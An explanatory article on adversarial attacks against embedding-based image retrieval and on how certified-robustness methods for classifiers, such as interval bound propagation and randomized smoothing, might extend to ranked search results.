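# Certified robustness for image retrieval: why classifier guarantees do not carry over directly

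## How image retrieval by embeddings works, and what a small perturbation does to it

Content-based image retrieval finds the pictures in a collection that look most like one the user submits, without needing captions or tags. Online shops use it to suggest similar products, doctors to look up comparable scans, and security staff to find one person in footage from several cameras. Modern systems compare images with neural networks, whose output can change completely when an attacker alters an image too slightly for people to notice.

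For classifiers, which assign an image one label from a fixed set, researchers can prove that no change to a given image up to a certain size alters its label. Certified robustness for image retrieval is the attempt to work out what to prove about a search engine's ranked list, and how to prove it, which is less obvious than for a single label.

### From an image to a ranked list

The image a user submits is the *query*, and the stored images make up the *gallery*. An *encoder*, nowadays a neural network, turns each image into an *embedding*, a vector that typically has some hundreds of entries. The operator can run the encoder over the whole gallery in advance and store the results. When a query $q$ arrives, the system computes its embedding $f(q)$, measures the distance from there to the embedding of every gallery image $c$,

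$$d(q,c)=\lVert f(q)-f(c)\rVert_2,$$

and sorts the gallery from the smallest distance to the largest. The user sees the *top-K*, the K nearest gallery images. The rank of a gallery image is one plus the number of gallery images that lie closer to the query.

Many systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, instead of distance. If every embedding has length 1, then $\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$, so both measures rank the gallery in the same order. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes a pipeline of this kind. The system resizes the image, runs a convolutional network over it, pools the activations into one vector, scales that vector to length 1 and compares it with the gallery by inner product.

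The usual score for such a system is *Recall@K*. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) defines it as 1 if at least one of the K nearest gallery images has the same class as the query, and 0 otherwise. The average over all test queries is the share of searches that return at least one correct image in the top K. Recall@10 counts a search as a success even if nine wrong images precede one right one, and Recall@1 ignores everything below first place. Landmark benchmarks more often use mean average precision (mAP), which is high only if all the relevant images come early in the list.

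An encoder has to learn which images belong close together, and the name for this kind of training is *metric learning*. A standard recipe takes three images at a time: a query $q$, a gallery image $c_p$ that should rank high for it, and another, $c_n$, that should rank lower. The triplet loss is

$$L(q,c_p,c_n)=\max\bigl(0,\ \beta+d(q,c_p)-d(q,c_n)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that the designer picks. The loss is zero once the wrong image lies at least $\beta$ farther from the query than the right one. Otherwise, training adjusts the weights of the network to pull the right image in and push the wrong one out. There are many other losses, some of which compare images with learned or fixed stand-ins for a class, but Wu and colleagues cite comparisons in which the different losses performed about equally well under equal training conditions.

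That formula contains no list of classes. The encoder produces a position in space, so the operator can search for kinds of things that the training images never showed, and usually does. Tolias and colleagues, for example, searched landmarks and holiday photographs with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of objects and animals. A classifier gives one score for each of a fixed set of outputs, whereas a retrieval system searches whatever gallery its operator loads, which may change from week to week.

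### How big is a small change?

A *perturbation* $\delta$ is a change to the pixel values of an image. Pixel values here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). There are two common ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single value.

A robustness result under an $\ell_2$ limit does not translate neatly into one under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, because the two limits allow different changes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an $\ell_2$ size of 3 in some of its tests. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Spread evenly over such an image, a change of that size is $3/\sqrt{150528}\approx 0.0077$ per value, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in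 an ordinary image file, which nobody would notice. But the same $\ell_2$ limit also lets an attacker turn three pixels from pure black to pure white and leave the rest unchanged. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 rules this out, since no value may move by more than four steps. However, it lets every value move by four steps at once, which gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 6.1.

### Attacking the query, attacking the gallery

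An attacker can perturb the image a user submits, which is called a *query attack*, or an image stored in the gallery, which is called a *gallery attack*. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical query attack in which an advertising company intercepts queries sent to a shop and alters them to favour certain products. In a gallery attack, a seller might perturb the photograph of his own product, or of a competitor's if he has access to it.

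Suppose the attacker wants to promote a set $T$ of gallery images by changing one query. What he would like to minimise is the sum of their ranks,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{Rank}(q+\delta,\,t),$$

with $\varepsilon$ as the limit on the size of the perturbation. The usual way to attack a neural network is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the pixels improves the objective fastest. Rank has no useful gradient. It is a whole number, which stays put under almost every tiny change of the image and then jumps. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace it with a sum of distance differences over the gallery $G$:

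$$\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{c\in G}\max\bigl(0,\ d(q+\delta,t)-d(q+\delta,c)\bigr).$$

A term in this sum is positive whenever an image $c$ is closer to the query than the target $t$ is, and its size is the difference between the two distances. For a single target, the sum reaches zero when the target ranks first. The sum is the triplet loss without the constant $\beta$, minimized by adjusting the query's pixels instead of the network's weights. To push the targets down the ranking, the attacker swaps the signs of the two distances.

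The gallery attack looks almost the same on paper. Now the perturbation sits on a single gallery image $t$, and the attacker sums over a set $Q$ of queries for which he wants it to appear:

$$\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{c\in G}\max\bigl(0,\ d(q,t+\delta)-d(q,c)\bigr).$$

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2025) describes both attacks in this form. Perturbing a query moves its embedding and so changes its distance to every image in the gallery, but only for that search, whereas perturbing a gallery image changes one distance in every user's searches until someone removes the image.

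An attacker who just wants the search to fail needs only the encoder and no knowledge of the gallery. Croce and colleagues push the query's embedding as far as they can from its original position.

### Five points on a plane

An example with two-coordinate embeddings shows why a small shift can matter. The query's embedding is at (0, 0), with five gallery images around it, and a perturbation moves it 0.2 to the left, to (−0.2, 0).

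| Gallery image | Embedding | Distance before | Rank before | Distance after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.20 | 3 |
| B | (−0.8, 0.8) | 1.13 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C | (0.3, −1.2) | 1.24 | 3 | 1.30 | 4 |
| D | (−1.3, −0.2) | 1.32 | 4 | 1.12 | 2 |
| E | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.50 | 5 | 1.63 | 5 |

Four of the five images change places. The image that ranked first drops to third, and D climbs from fourth to second. The shift was only a fifth of the distance to the nearest neighbour, but it changed the ranking because the gallery images lie at similar distances from the query and in different directions. Moving towards D means moving away from A, so one distance shrinks as the other grows. A shift of length 0.2 can change any one distance by at most 0.2, so it can close a gap of at most 0.4 between two of them. A was closer than D by 0.32, which is within that limit,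 but no shift of this length could have put E ahead of A, because the gap between them was 0.50.

Whether the attack has done harm depends on how we measure harm. If A and B both show the same product as the query, Recall@1 is 1 before and after the attack, but the seller whose photograph is A has lost the top position in the results.

A gallery attack in the same sketch would move D instead of the query. To overtake A, D would have to move more than 0.32 towards the query, farther than the query itself had to move, and the order of the other four images would not change. In a real system, the embedding has hundreds of coordinates and the gallery may hold millions of images, so there are many more neighbours at nearly equal distances and many more directions to move in. The sketch does not show how far a barely visible change to the pixels can move an embedding, but experiments suggest that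 for ordinary encoders the distance is very large.

### What attackers have achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested their attacks on Stanford Online Products, which contains 120,000 photographs of some 23,000 products from eBay. Their encoder was a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, trained with the triplet loss to a Recall@1 of 63.1%. The attacker had full knowledge of the encoder and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps. Ranks are given as a percentage of the list, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom, so a randomly chosen gallery image ranks at 50% on average. Perturbing that one image to raise its rank for a single query moved it to 0.0%, and perturbing images from the top of the list to lower their rank moved them from 1.9% to 99.7%.

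Query attacks were somewhat weaker. They raised a random target from 50% to 4.8% of the way down the ranking, and lowered a target near the top from 0.5% to 54.9%. This is partly because Zhou and colleagues also required the altered query to keep its five best other results near the top, since irrelevant results would make a user suspicious. The attack was also weaker when one altered query had to promote ten images, which reached only 25.8% on average, whereas one altered gallery image could rise to 2.6% for ten queries together.

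The same limit of 0.01 had little effect on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, where a gallery image moved up only from 50% to 44.6% in the ranking. A limit of 0.3, which is plainly visible, moved it to 2.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that encoders for harder data are easier to attack, and they suspect that systems in real use are even more vulnerable. That may be right, but the comparison does not separate the difficulty of the data from the size of the images. An MNIST image has 784 values and a product photograph has far more, so the same limit per value allows a much larger total change.

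Tolias and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to search for an image without revealing it. He might want to know whether a private photograph of his is circulating on the web, but not want to give it to the search engine. He therefore alters a picture of a flower until its embedding matches that of the photograph. On four standard benchmarks, with the network known and the images at their original resolution, the flower retrieved nearly the same results as the real query. For a ResNet-18, the mAP never fell more than 3 points below the original under any variant of the attack, and it often stayed within 1. The attack only had to conceal the private photograph, so the changes to the flower could be visible. On one of the benchmarks the average squared change per value was 0.0177, or a typical change of about 34 brightness steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what embeddings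 ignore than of what imperceptible attacks can do, as it shows that two images that look nothing alike can have nearly the same embedding.

The attack failed against a network that had not been used to make the flower, with mAP on the Oxford landmarks falling from 38.1 to 3.2. This was somewhat reassuring in 2019, since an outsider would rarely know which network a search engine ran. It is less reassuring now because many retrieval systems use one of a few public encoders, above all CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text that learn from captioned pictures to place an image and its caption at nearby points.

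Croce and colleagues tested query attacks on encoders of this type. On the Oxford and Paris landmark benchmarks, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 4/255 brought the mAP of an ordinary CLIP encoder close to zero. They also tested a CLIP-based content filter that decides whether an image is sexually explicit by finding its nearest neighbour in a pool of labelled images and copying the label. With a pool of 1,500 images in three classes (safe, unsafe and a buffer class), the filter recognised 91.6% of unsafe images. After a perturbation of 8/255, it recognised 4.2% and classified 89.0% of them as safe. The attacker had not seen the pool, but had the public encoder and used sixteen safe images of his own as targets.

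Other systems built on the same embedding are also exposed. LAION, which released one of the largest public sets of captioned images, screened that set for unsafe images with a small classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input. When Croce and colleagues attacked the CLIP encoder, without using the classifier, the share of unsafe images the classifier caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%.

Gallery attacks have also grown in scale. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tried to make a single image turn up for as many searches as possible. They used a gallery of 5,000 photographs and 25,000 text captions as queries. They computed a perturbation of 16/255 from only 100 sample captions, and one image altered this way ranked first for more than 21,000 queries. No unaltered image in the gallery ranked first for more than 102.

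That number comes from searching images by text and does not carry over to searching images by image, where the attack is much weaker at the very top of the list. In a gallery of 200 bird photographs, with a CLIP encoder, the altered image ranked first for just 4.1% of the queries. It made the top 10 for 90.7%, but the top 10 is 5% of so small a gallery. Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Embeddings of images cluster together, and so do embeddings of texts, with a wide gap between the clusters. In one of their encoders, the average cosine similarity between two random images was 0.292, against 0.014 between an image and a text. A caption is thus rather far even from its correct photograph, so an altered image can outrank all the unaltered ones by moving a little way across the gap. An image query already has close neighbours, and an altered image has to get closer than they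 are to rank first. The attack also worked to some extent in a less artificial setting. On an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings, an image that the attackers had prepared on a different, public version of CLIP reached the top five for 31.7% of queries.

### Defences, and why they left people wanting proofs

The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the network repeatedly during training so that it learns to handle altered images. This works tolerably well for classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues applied the standard procedure to retrieval, the training loss diverged. They think this may be because the altered images were too strong for the encoder to learn from. Retrieval also has four different attacks to defend against, since an attacker can raise or lower a gallery image's rank by altering either the query or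 the gallery image itself, and training against each separately is unattractive. Because all four attacks need to move an embedding a long way, Zhou and colleagues trained on images altered to shift the embedding as far as possible in any direction. This trains the encoder to move the embedding less when an image is altered.

This time the training converged, but Recall@1 on the product photographs fell from 63.1% to 46.4%. Under attack at the 0.01 limit, a promoted gallery image reached a position 7.5% of the way down the list, compared with 0.0% before, and a demoted one fell to 66.4%, compared with 99.7% before. A seller could therefore still move a product from the middle of the list into the top 8%. At a limit of 0.06, the training gave almost no protection, with promoted images reaching 0.1% and demoted ones 97.3%. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) later introduced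 a modified triplet loss, intended to stop attacks from pulling right and wrong images together, and reported significantly better robustness.

Croce and colleagues got much more encouraging results by further training a finished CLIP encoder so that the embedding of a perturbed image stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. In the content filter, the new encoder recognised 92.2% of unsafe images without an attack, no worse than before, and 75.0% under the same attack that had reduced ordinary CLIP to 4.2%. It lost only a little accuracy on the landmarks. These results weaken an objection from Zhang and colleagues, who doubted that adversarial training could scale to realistic encoders. They also argued that the task itself makes robustness difficult, because an encoder must respond to fine differences between images to tell them apart, and an attacker exploits that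 responsiveness. This difficulty is real, but evidently less limiting than they supposed. However, when the attacker instead tried to get harmless images flagged, the hardened filter recognised only 50.6% of safe images as safe.

Other defences leave the encoder unchanged and process its inputs or outputs, and Zhang and colleagues tested several. Compressing, blurring or distorting images before the search lowered the share of correct first results by 14.1% on average even with no attacker present, and an attacker who accounted for these operations still got his image ranked first for 24.6% of queries. Penalising gallery images that turn up in suspiciously many searches cut the first-place share of the image aimed at all queries from 85.1% to zero. It hardly worked against images aimed at one topic, which still ranked first for 95.3% of the queries in their chosen cluster. *Adversarial Hubness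 Detector* (2026) similarly scans the gallery for planted items so that the operator can remove them. Such a scan can be useful, but it does not protect against a perturbed query.

In all these cases, the evidence for a defence is that certain attacks failed against it. Croce and colleagues also checked their similarity tests with longer attacks and with one that does not use gradients, and found no great difference. Even so, a figure such as 75.0% is only an upper limit on robustness, because their attack succeeded on the remaining quarter of the images and a better attack may succeed on more. Wu and colleagues and Kakizaki and colleagues both give this as their reason for seeking another approach. Defences that withstood known attacks have tended to fail against *adaptive* ones, which are designed with the defence in mind, and the defenders then start again. Ending this cycle requires a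 lower limit on robustness. A *certificate* provides one by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size, however it is found, changes the result. Such proofs already existed for classifiers.

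## What a certificate for a classifier proves

A classifier $h$, which gives an image $x$ the label $h(x)$, is robust at $x$ up to size $\varepsilon$ if

$$h(x+\delta)=h(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

that is, if no perturbation of that size or smaller changes the label. A certificate is a proof of this for one image, one norm and one value of $\varepsilon$. The largest $\varepsilon$ for which the proof goes through is the image's *certified radius*. It differs from image to image, and an image close to the border between two classes may have almost none.

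*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a proof shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a wolf as a dog, the certificate only guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$.

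### Why the proofs miss some robust images

Ideally, a program would take a network, an image and a limit $\varepsilon$, and either prove that no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ changes the label or find one that does. Such exact methods exist, but they are slow. Most networks contain ReLU units, which let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were active, the network would be a linear function and the worst perturbation would be easy to find. However, a perturbation can switch units on and off, and $n$ units whose state is not fixed allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled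 beyond networks of about 100,000 activations.

A long search for a successful attack cannot replace a certificate, because the search can miss an attack that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network classifies a handwritten eight. An attack of 200 gradient steps, restarted ten times from random positions, found no misclassified image within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 from the original. An exhaustive search found an image within the same distance that the network classified as a two.

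Practical methods therefore check a condition that is easier to test and that guarantees the label cannot change. If the condition fails, the image may be vulnerable, or it may be robust and the method too crude to show it.

### Interval bound propagation

One way to get such a condition is to follow the whole range of possible inputs through the network. If no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, each value lies in an interval from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$. Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, an interval that is sure to contain every number the network could produce. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$, the rule is simplest with the midpoints $\mu$ of the intervals and their half-widths $r$:

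$$\mu_{\text{new}}=W\mu+b,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so we can simply apply it to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, this gives a lower limit $\underline z_j$ and an upper limit $\overline z_j$ on the score (or *logit*) of each class $j$. The certificate for class $y$ holds if

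$$\underline z_y-\overline z_j>0\quad\text{for every other class }j,$$

which means that the winner at its worst still beats every rival at its best.

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, and a network has two hidden units, $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $v=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. The score of class A is $v$, and the score of class B is $2u$.

| Quantity | Clean image | Limits for ε = 0.05 | Limits for ε = 0.12 |
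|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.44 |
| $v$ | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| Score of A | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| Score of B | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Worst-case margin of A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.12 |

The test certifies label A for $\varepsilon=0.05$ but fails for $\varepsilon=0.12$, even though A still wins there. The worst image within that limit is (0.72, 0.28), which scores 1.0 for A and 0.88 for B. The intervals are too pessimistic because they combine B's highest score, which requires raising $x_1$, with A's lowest score, which requires lowering it, and no single image can do both. For this image, the method certifies perturbation sizes just short of 0.10, whereas the true limit is 0.15.

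In a deep network this slack builds up at every layer. Gowal and colleagues remove a little of it by merging the last layer with the comparison, which lets them limit the difference between two scores directly instead of limiting each score and then subtracting. This helps whenever the same hidden unit feeds both scores. They reduce the slack mainly through training. Computing the limits takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, so they can do it at every training step and penalise the network for its worst-case scores as well as its actual mistakes. They start with $\varepsilon=0$ and raise it slowly, since training was unstable otherwise. The network then adapts until the crude limits fit it well.

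On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trained networks left at most 8.05% of test images wrong or unproven at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, compared with the previous best of 19.32%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the figure was 67.96% at 8/255. Both results came from running an exact solver on the trained networks for up to ten minutes per image. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, 93.87% of images remained wrong or unproven even at 1/255, so the certified accuracy was about 6%. That is better than the 0.1% from always guessing the same one of the thousand classes, but too low for practical use.

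### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It replaces the classifier $h$ with a new one, $g$, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the label that $h$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\bigl(h(x+\eta)=c\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise on each pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the winner's share of the votes and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below

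$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into such a threshold. Suppose that $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$.

To see why the formula holds, consider the case of two classes and ask how badly the vote could go after a perturbation $\delta$, given only that A won a share $p_A$ before it. The noisy copies of $x$ and those of $x+\delta$ form two overlapping clouds. The worst possible classifier puts a flat border between A and the other label, at right angles to $\delta$, so that the shift carries as many copies as possible across it. Even then A keeps a share of

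$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to about 75%, and reducing it to 50% takes a perturbation of size at least 0.64. The noise is much larger, with an $\ell_2$ size of about 194 for $\sigma=0.5$ on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The theorem holds for any $h$, including networks too large to check exactly. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any larger perturbation there is some classifier with the same shares whose winner changes.

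Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit on its share that is wrong at most once in a thousand times. They assign all of the remaining share to the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p_A)$, where $\underline p_A$ is the lower limit. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the lower limit does not exceed one half, the procedure *abstains*, meaning it returns no certificate.

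The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all the copies agree, the lower limit stays below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies or $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. Certifying large radii therefore takes a lot of computation. One certificate for an ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 such pictures at over 1,500 GPU-hours. That paper proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares.

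Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, but the system may also abstain if the vote is too close. With $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Inside the certified radius, an attacker cannot make another label win, but the certificate does not rule out an attack that brings the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains.

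### The same result as a limit on slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived Cohen's radius from a more general fact. Let $s$ be any function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let $\hat s(x)$ be its average over noisy copies of $x$. Then

$$\bigl|\Phi^{-1}(\hat s(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(\hat s(x))\bigr|\le\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}.$$

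After the transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$, the average changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of $\ell_2$ change in the image. This Lipschitz bound holds however erratic $s$ is. The proof uses the flat border again, because among all functions with a given average, the average changes fastest for the function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other.

A vote share is the average of a function that is 1 when $h$ returns the label and 0 otherwise. So a perturbation of size $r$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ each. The two cannot meet until $2r/\sigma$ equals the initial gap between them, and solving for $r$ gives Cohen's formula.

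Using $\Phi^{-1}$ gives a larger certified radius. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, in which the average itself changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma\approx0.8/\sigma$ per unit of input change. In the example with 90% and 10% of the votes, this bound gives a radius of only 0.25 instead of 0.64, and no lead would bring it above 0.31.

The inequality also works in reverse. If we know an average $p$, then after any perturbation of size $r$ the new average lies between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, these limits do not depend on the model's architecture or the particular image. The quantity $s$ can be anything between 0 and 1 that is computed from an image, not only a vote.

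### Staying among the top k labels

Some classification services return several labels at once. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) therefore certifies the weaker statement that a given label $l$ remains among the $k$ labels with the most votes.

For $l$ to drop out, $k$ other labels have to overtake it. Take the $k$ strongest rivals, and let $S_t$ be the $t$ weakest of them, with a joint vote share of $p_{S_t}$. After a perturbation of size $R$, the joint share is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t})+R/\sigma)$, so at least one label in the group has no more than $1/t$ of that. As long as $l$ keeps more votes than this, it cannot have fallen behind all $k$ rivals. The certified radius is the $R$ that solves

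$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)=\min_{1\le t\le k}\ \frac1t\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t})+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $k=1$ this is Cohen's formula. For larger $k$ there is no closed-form solution, so Jia and colleagues find $R$ by repeatedly halving an interval.

Suppose that three labels have 50%, 25% and 25% of the votes and that $\sigma=0.5$. The leading label is certain to stay first up to a radius of 0.17, where one of the other two might catch up. It drops out of the top two only if both others overtake it, and the votes it loses have to be split between them. Treating those two as one group with 50% of the votes gives a radius of 0.22 within which the leading label is certain to stay in the top two.

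On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$, the correct label was certified to stay first under any perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below 0.5 for 46.6% of test images. The share was 57.8% for staying in the top three and 62.8% for staying in the top five. These certificates guarantee only membership in the top k, so a label certified to stay in the top five may still fall from first place to fifth. Jia and colleagues leave certifying top-k rankings to future work.

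### How much of ImageNet researchers can certify

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on full-size ImageNet pictures at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, falling to 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. They tested 500 pictures with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which they had trained on noisy images because ordinary training doesn't include them. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. Without any attack, the smoothed classifier was right 67% of the time with noise of $\sigma=0.25$ but only 44% with $\sigma=1$. Salman and colleagues used the same certification method but trained the base network on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0.

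More recent work has tried to obtain proofs without sampling. If $L$ is an upper limit on the slope of the whole vector of scores, then the winning score's lead over the second-highest score, divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, is a certified $\ell_2$ radius that can be computed in a single run of the network. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid $L$, but for ordinary networks it is so large that the radius is close to zero. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase distances, so that $L=1$. This rules out the standard attention layer, the main component of transformers, because its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

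*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network from matrices that preserve distances and shifts that move parts of the image representation sideways, without attention or convolutions. With two billion parameters, the network reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network of this kind in their comparison. A second version, trained for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), reaches 41.2% at that radius. Without an attack, the two networks classify 41.0% and 57.0% of images correctly, respectively. The 22.4% at radius 1 is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019, but Hu and colleagues' proofs are free of sampling error and need one run of the network instead of 100,000.

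All these radii are small compared with the attacks on retrieval systems. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image covers every perturbation that moves no value by more than a third of a brightness step, whereas Croce and colleagues disabled CLIP encoders by moving values up to four steps. Different noise would not help much. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved that smoothing based only on vote shares cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an $\ell_\infty$ radius of order $1/\sqrt d$ for images with $d$ values, even if the noise varies from image to image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $1/\sqrt d$ is about two thirds of a brightness step, though the theorem leaves a constant factor open.

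### What the proofs assume

The proofs share four premises, which are natural for a classifier but not obviously so for a search engine:

1. The possible outputs form a finite set that is fixed in advance. The interval test compares the winner with every other class, and when Jia and colleagues estimate each label's share separately, they divide the permitted error by the number of labels.
2. Each output has a single number attached to it, a score or a share of the votes, and the proof limits how far a perturbation can move that number.
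3. The winner leads by a usable margin. Every radius above shrinks to zero as the lead does, and Brau and colleagues warn that a network with $L=1$ whose training ignored the margin gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.
4. The attacker changes only the input image. He may know the network's weights and search for as long as he likes, but the weights and the set of classes stay as they were when the defender computed the certificate.

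## What it could mean to certify a ranked list

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the one label it returns stays the same. For a ranked list, we first have to decide what should stay the same, and a guarantee that is useful to one person may be useless to another. In the sketch with five points, the perturbation moved photograph A from first place to third but left another photograph of the right product on top. A shopper looking for that product has lost nothing, while the seller of A has lost the best position on the page. The content filter that Croce and colleagues attacked copies the label of the nearest image in its pool, so its operator only needs the class of that image to stay the same.

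### Seven guarantees

Let $T_K(q)$ be the set of the $K$ gallery images nearest to the query $q$. Suppose for now that the attacker changes only the query, by a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. Each guarantee in the table must hold for every such perturbation.

The last column applies the guarantees to the five-point sketch, with A and B as the photographs of the right product and K = 2. It gives the length of the shortest shift of the query's embedding that breaks each guarantee. We can work this out exactly in the plane, because two images change order in the ranking when the query crosses the line halfway between them.

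| Guarantee | Condition | Shortest shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right-class image stays in the top K | $T_K(q+\delta)$ contains an image of the query's class | 0.211 |
| The nearest image keeps its class | The images nearest to $q+\delta$ and to $q$ have the same class | 0.191 |
| The nearest image stays the same | $T_1(q+\delta)=T_1(q)$ | 0.071 |
| A given image $c$ moves by at most $\alpha$ ranks | $\lvert\mathrm{Rank}(q+\delta,c)-\mathrm{Rank}(q,c)\rvert\le\alpha$ | 0.158 (for A, with $\alpha=1$) |
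| No outsider enters the top K | $T_K(q+\delta)\subseteq T_K(q)$ | 0.055 |
| The top-K set is unchanged | $T_K(q+\delta)=T_K(q)$ | 0.055 |
| The whole order is unchanged | $\mathrm{Rank}(q+\delta,c)=\mathrm{Rank}(q,c)$ for every $c$ | 0.053 |

The earlier shift of 0.2 to the left kept a correct photograph in first place, but in the table that guarantee fails at 0.191 because a certificate has to cover the worst direction. A different shift of length 0.2, mostly downwards, puts the wrong product, C, first.

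The rows run roughly from weak to strong, but a later row does not always imply the earlier ones. If the whole order is fixed, every other property of the list is fixed too. If the nearest image stays the same, it keeps its class, and if that class is the right one, the top K contains a right image for every K. An unchanged top-K set still contains a right image if it had one before, but the order inside the set can change, so a wrong image in tenth place could move to first.

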